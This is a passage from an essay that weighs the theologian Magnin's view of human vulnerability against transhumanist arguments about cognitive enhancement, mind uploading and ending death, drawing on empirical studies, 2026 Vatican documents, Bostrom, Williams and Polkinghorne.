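Later researchers have found similar results in some extreme conditions. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of French people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Only 91 of the 168 people contacted had replied, so unhappy people may have been less likely to take part. Unhappiness was associated with anxiety and with dissatisfaction about mobility, leisure and the recovery of speech. Better technology could help with several of these.

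Healthy people may also misjudge what illness is like from day to day. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their moods at random moments for a week. The two groups reported much the same moods, though healthy people expected dialysis to make them far less happy.

Richard Lucas (2007) used large German and British surveys to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. On average, their life satisfaction fell markedly and recovered little. This is stronger evidence on the effect of becoming disabled because it compares people with their earlier selves. Many disabled people live well, but becoming disabled can still harm them.

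None of these studies measures growth. Patricia Frazier and colleagues came closer in 2009 by surveying 122 students before and after a traumatic event. The growth students reported was only weakly related to the change in their answers about their relationships, sense of purpose and other qualities, so people can sincerely report growth that did not happen. The students had only a few weeks to change, so the study does not rule out the slow growth Magnin has in mind, but it is a reason not to rely on testimony alone.

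### Two Catholic texts of 2026

Two Vatican texts of 2026 take up the same question. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published *Quo vadis, humanitas?* in March. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May and carries more authority.

The International Theological Commission begins with human greatness and fragility together. Its members reject both a faith in technology that ignores human limits and a resignation that accepts them all. They say people can treat finitude as absolute, escape from it into a false infinity, try to come to terms with it, or live in the tension between the finite and the infinite while hoping for fulfilment as a gift. They recommend the last, and in their conclusion they present a share in God's life as "true humanisation", much as Magnin speaks of a true "augmentation". They find transhumanism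 naive and arrogant, but they distinguish it from a posthumanism that gives up the special value of human beings, a distinction Magnin tends not to make.

Leo is more positive about limits. In paragraph 118 he criticises the habit of seeing disability, illness, old age and suffering mainly as defects to correct, and says that people often flourish through their limits. Cardinal Fernandez (2026), who presented the encyclical, expressed deep gratitude for the medical care that new technologies offer, but objected to making the removal of every limit the great ideal. Montoya Camacho (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas or human vulnerability in the age of AI*, reads the encyclical as claiming only that frailty can open people to care and friendship, without idealising suffering.

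This is very close to Magnin's "possible place of growth", but all three draw on a common tradition, so the likeness is not evidence that he influenced either text. The pope's list also raises the same difficulty as Magnin's two senses of vulnerability. Depending on other people may well be part of any good human life, but a painful illness is a different kind of limit, and the growth some people find through it does not make it part of being human.

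### What a reader without faith can keep

Magnin's claim about weakness changes for a reader who does not believe in God and so cannot hope for fulfilment as God's gift. A person with late dementia can no longer work on her weakness or learn from it, but a Christian can say that her fulfilment still lies ahead. A secular reader can say that she still matters and that her carers may become kinder, but their growth would be a poor reason for her to be ill.

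Much of the rest of the argument does not depend on the theology. Magnin credits "other humanist currents", along with Christianity, with seeing human greatness even in weakness. An atheist can agree with Zundel that people become themselves by receiving from others and giving in return, and with Pascal that it is better to know one's weaknesses than to hide them. She then has good reasons to refuse an enhancement that would make her indifferent to her friends, even if it also made her cleverer, but these are not reasons to refuse one that would give her another fifty healthy years with them.

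## Enhancement, mind uploading and the end of death: where the two sides part

In the PLASTIR article, Magnin wants people to welcome new devices without "demonising" them, pick out the uses that really serve human beings, and reject the rest. In *La mesure humaine dans le post et le transhumanisme*, Magnin (2019) asks what criteria could be used to sort transhumanist projects in this way, and looks for an answer in what biologists are discovering about the complexity of life and in the Christian account of the person.

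He has since turned to artificial intelligence. In January 2026 he gave a training session for the French bishops' conference called "Introduction to AI in the Church". *Face aux défis posés par l'intelligence artificielle, que répondent les chrétiens ?* (2026), an article in the diocesan magazine Chrétiens en Morbihan, cites the session when presenting *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, as a framework for discerning what AI is, what it can and cannot do, and what responsibilities come with it.

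### Enhancement: the student before the exam

Magnin's main test is the harmony of body, psyche and spirit in their surroundings, though in the cyborg paper he calls it one important criterion among others. In the PLASTIR article, he adds that someone must keep checking the risks and that the benefits should not go only to a few people.

Magnin's most useful example is a student who has her memory stimulated before an exam. He doesn't object to the stimulation, but he thinks it cannot replace her judgement.

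A drug experiment gives him some support. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues reported on 40 healthy adults who took three so-called smart drugs and a placebo on different days. Each time, they tried to solve hard puzzles that required picking the most valuable set of objects under a weight limit. On the drugs they worked longer and made more moves, but chose their moves less well.

Suppose, though, that the student's stimulation is safe and does improve her memory. Her psyche may benefit if she panics less, or suffer if she comes to believe she can't pass without the device. The spirit is harder to assess, but one could ask whether she still cares about the subject or only about the mark. Her surroundings include her classmates, who may feel they have to buy the same device to keep up. One student could therefore pass Magnin's test and another fail it with the same device. A good teacher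 would want to ask these questions, but they would be of little use in writing laws.

Officials tend to need categories they can check. CCNE (2026), France's national ethics committee, calls a neurotechnology invasive if it requires implanted hardware or makes lesions in the brain, even without opening the skin. This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't capture what Magnin cares about. A non-invasive headband would fail his test if it made the student dependent on it, whereas the paralysed man's invasive implants pass.

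Magnin's demand that users be "accompanied" with psychological support is more practical. He wants this even for improvements he welcomes, so that people can take them into their lives "for the best" and work on any side effects. Hospitals already do something like this for people with cochlear implants, who often need months of practice to make sense of the new signal. A healthy customer who buys a compass implant may get no such help. Magnin does not explain who would provide the support, or whether an adult could refuse it. If she could not, a defender of morphological freedom would object that she needed someone else's permission to change her own body.

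Magnin also wants technology to develop the "power to be oneself", a phrase he takes from Habermas without naming a work. Habermas discussed the idea, which he had found in Kierkegaard, in *The Future of Human Nature*, his 2001 book on genetic engineering. He feared that a person whose parents had chosen her genes to suit their own plans might not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who designed her. He allowed an exception for preventing serious disease, because the child can be presumed to agree. His worry is about what some people do to others before birth. The student chooses the stimulation herself, so it applies to her only loosely, for example if her parents or school pressed her into it.

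Magnin's test would be of little use if it never led anyone to refuse anything, and he names no device that fails it. He comes closest with doping in sport, whose new forms, he writes, do not leave athletes unscathed. The Catholic Herald's *Only Jesus offers us a glorified body, not transhumanism* (2024) describes a clearer case, in which a healthy person gets a brain implant that lets her recite ChatGPT's answers to people's questions. The writer denies that this would enhance her, since the words would not come from her soul, and expects her own ability to form sentences to decline. The implant also fails Magnin's test, which does not rely on the soul, because it does her thinking for her and leaves her nothing to make her own. A speech device for someone who cannot talk is different, since she decides what to say with it.

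The test therefore works best against devices that replace a person's own activity, but most transhumanists want devices that extend it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, made their case in a 2005 paper, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. Critics such as Leon Kass thought people should respect what nature has given them. Bostrom replied that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and that we are wise to refuse some of them, including cancer, dementia and ageing.

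He also distinguished dignity as the moral status that all persons share from dignity as a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. In his view, enhancement need not remove the first and might increase the second. He added that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, because what we are depends on our tools and institutions as well as our genes. In response to fears like Habermas's, he argued that better health, more talents and more self-control usually give people more options in life than they take away.

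Much of this doesn't apply to Magnin, who doesn't treat nature as untouchable and would welcome a better memory. Bostrom's posthuman is also less extreme than Magnin's "invulnerable cyborg". In Christianity Today's *The Transhumanist Question*, the theologian Miroslav Volf quotes Bostrom's definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion, far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. Someone who stayed healthy until 200 would qualify but would still have many limits.

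Magnin and Bostrom disagree more deeply about how to tell whether a change is an improvement. Bostrom would leave most such decisions to the person concerned. On Magnin's view, she can be wrong even when she is pleased with the result, because she may have gained a function but lost some of the harmony between the parts of her life. People do make mistakes of this kind, such as taking a better-paid job and regretting it. But a priest or an ethics committee can also be wrong about what would be good for her, and she has to live with the decision.

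### Mind uploading: the body as part of the person

Magnin's two shorter texts each give mind uploading only one sentence. He treats it as one of the fantasies that surround transhumanism and does not argue against it separately.

Magnin's account of the person suggests an argument against mind uploading, reconstructed here. If a human being is body, psyche and spirit together, in constant exchange with the world, an upload would keep at most the patterns of the psyche. Whatever ran on the machine would be a part of a person, or a record of one, and the person herself would be gone.

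Rodrigues (2019), in *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme*, comes close to this argument when he asks whether eliminating the physical body doesn't simply eliminate the human being. He adds that people recognise their common humanity through flesh. People live in their bodies and are also present to others through them.

Transhumanists had an answer to this before Magnin wrote. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report on how one might scan a particular brain and build a software model that behaved in essentially the same way. They expected an emulation to need a simulated body and environment, and synapses that changed with experience. Such an emulation could feel hungry, learn a language and miss its friends.

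Researchers were still a long way from uploading a human mind at the end of 2025. In 2024 an international consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple computer model. By switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, they could predict which other neurons real flies use to start feeding. In 2025 another consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody had emulated the whole brain of any mammal.

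The fly model lacks what Magnin stresses in biology. Its connections have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn, and it has no body. In 2025 a team from the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind published a detailed simulation of a fly's body that can walk and fly, but the team controlled it with an artificial neural network trained for the purpose, not a copy of a fly's brain. These gaps are engineering problems, and people are working on them. If they ever closed them for a human brain, the reconstructed objection would fail as it stands, because the emulation would have a body of sorts and be open to its surroundings.

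It would be harder to settle whether the emulation would be the same person. The Catholic Herald traces the disagreement to Hume and Aristotle. On Hume's view, as the article presents it, a person continues as long as her train of connected thoughts does, whatever happens to her physical make-up, so a Humean could hope to survive in a computer. An Aristotelian could not, because on Aristotle's view a person is one living organism from beginning to end, and her soul is what makes her body alive. The Catholic Church endorsed this account of the soul at the Council of Vienne in 1311–12.

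The Humean also faces a difficulty, because if technicians can run one copy of her, they can run two. The copies will soon lead different lives, so they can't both be her. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best answer in the 1980s, arguing that identity is not what matters in survival. If someone in the future has my memories, character and plans, and has them because I did, then I have most of what I wanted from staying alive, even if there are two such people.

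No experiment could decide between these views, because an emulation would remember the original person's childhood and claim to be her whether or not it was. The disagreement matters in practice because Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most feasible way to scan a brain would be to cut it into thin slices. If the Aristotelian is right, this procedure kills the patient, and someone else wakes up with her memories. Magnin counts the body as part of the person, so in this case his test clearly rules the procedure out. A transhumanist who was already dying might still take the chance because she had little left to lose.

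### The end of death

Magnin objects to the wish to abolish death because it belongs to a larger dream of life without limits and almost without chance. He warns that this illusion could lead to disappointments with "tragic consequences". He does not argue in either of the shorter texts that death is good for the person who dies. His example of people who already use medicine as he would like is palliative care staff, who treat the whole person when they can no longer cure her.

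Bostrom mocked the acceptance of death in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, also from 2005. A dragon demands ten thousand people to eat every evening. Nobody can kill it, so the kingdom organises their delivery efficiently, and learned men explain why it is natural for a life to end in the dragon's jaws. When engineers finally propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality tells a public meeting that finitude is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy then shouts that the dragon is bad because it ate his grandmother. The missile kills the dragon, and the king thinks of everyone who died because his people started so late.

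In Bostrom's fable, the dragon stands for ageing, and he says plainly that he is defending more years of health, not more years of decline. A dragon attacks from outside, whereas people age through the workings of their own bodies, but that difference is not a reason to defend ageing. Tumours also grow from a patient's own cells, and nobody defends them for that reason. The satire applies more to Rodrigues than to Magnin, because Rodrigues describes dying as a natural process and, spiritually, a moment of fulfilment.

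Magnin has a better defence in the idea that some limits are constitutive of being human. Rodrigues, who cites Magnin's call for an "ethics of the limit", distinguishes the Greek *peras*, an end that one can reach but not go beyond, from *horos*, a border that one can cross in both directions. He accuses transhumanists of confusing the two. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which kind of limit death at 85 is. Even if mortality is part of being human, a particular lifespan need not be. Jeanne Calment died in France in 1997 at 122, and nobody thinks living that long made her any less human.

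Even a complete cure for ageing would leave people mortal. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, people would live for about a thousand years on average, and half would die before the age of 700. De Wolf (2023), in *Existe-t-il une version du transhumanisme compatible avec le christianisme ?*, distinguishes "amortality", the mere absence of death, from the immortality of Christian belief. The people in this example would not even have amortality. Rodrigues writes that the transhumanist project does not change the finitude of the human condition. If so, he can't also reject the project for abolishing that finitude.

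He also argues that, because resources are limited, a population that stopped dying would have to stop having children, and history would become a repetition of the same. This would be a grave loss, and it deserves more attention than it gets in Bostrom's fable. But the argument is about whole societies and gives no reason to think that a person who lived to 150 would be less human. A society could also have fewer children rather than none.

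The philosopher Bernard Williams made an argument that supports Magnin's case better. In a 1973 essay he discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and lived to 342. She is bored and cold, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Williams thought anyone who lived endlessly would face a dilemma. If their character stays the same, they will run out of things to care about, and if it changes enough to keep them interested, it is doubtful that they are still the person living that life. This closely resembles Magnin's balance between robustness and vulnerability, but over centuries.

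Some people would surely take longer than Makropulos to get bored, since they can enjoy friends, music and good meals many times. Even if Williams was right, his argument doesn't establish when a life should end, and he did not deny that death usually comes too soon. At most, his argument shows that people need to be able to stop extending their lives, as Makropulos does when she refuses to take the elixir again.

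### Resurrection and the Christian transhumanists

Christians have particular difficulty defending death because they hope for its end. Paul calls it the last enemy that God will destroy, and the Nicene Creed ends by looking forward to the resurrection of the dead. If mortality were essential to being human, people raised from the dead would no longer be human, which no orthodox Christian could accept.

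Some theologians conclude that transhumanists and Christians want much the same thing. De Wolf reports that most theologians consider the two incompatible, but he points to *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, a 2011 volume edited by the American theologian Ron Cole-Turner. Its back cover describes deep affinities between Christian belief and transhumanists' yearnings, "if not their technological methods". Cole-Turner has also traced the idea back to Dante, who coined the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for his transformation as he rose towards God in the *Paradiso*. The Catholic Herald quotes Cole-Turner as calling transhumanism an affirmation of the "radically transformative nature" of Christian hope.

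The usual answer is that Christians receive the resurrection rather than make it. The Catholic Herald argues that only a saviour can heal souls and bring bodies back to life. Rodrigues describes eternity as a relationship with God, which people can have only as a gift, and contrasts it with the endless succession of moments that technology might provide. He even calls the Christian's share in God's life a form of "augmentation". Magnin's wording allows for this answer, since he objects to the promise of another world "here below".

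This explains why no laboratory could produce what Christians hope for, but not why a laboratory shouldn't produce something else, such as a cure for ageing. Volf tells of a colleague at Yale who held up a blood-pressure pill in class and said that modern medicine works better than God. Volf replied that they both denied the same god, one who competes with human inventiveness. The God he believes in works through that inventiveness. A Christian who thinks this way can thank God for the pill and the chemist who made it, and could do the same for a drug that gave her another fifty years, as long as she didn't expect the drug to save her.

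One Christian account of life after death is closer to uploading than either side may like. John Polkinghorne, who like Magnin was a physicist before he became a priest, thought of the soul as a pattern of information that God remembers after death and gives a new body. On this view, a person can survive the destruction of her brain if someone preserves the whole pattern. Polkinghorne trusted God, but not engineers, to do this. Still, a Christian who agrees with him can't dismiss uploading merely because the old body is gone.

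The hope of resurrection also helps distinguish between limits that Magnin tends to group together. In Christian teaching, the risen still receive their life from God and share it with one another, but they no longer fall ill or die. So a Christian can hold that dependence will always be part of being human, but has to accept that a person can be free of illness and death and still be herself.
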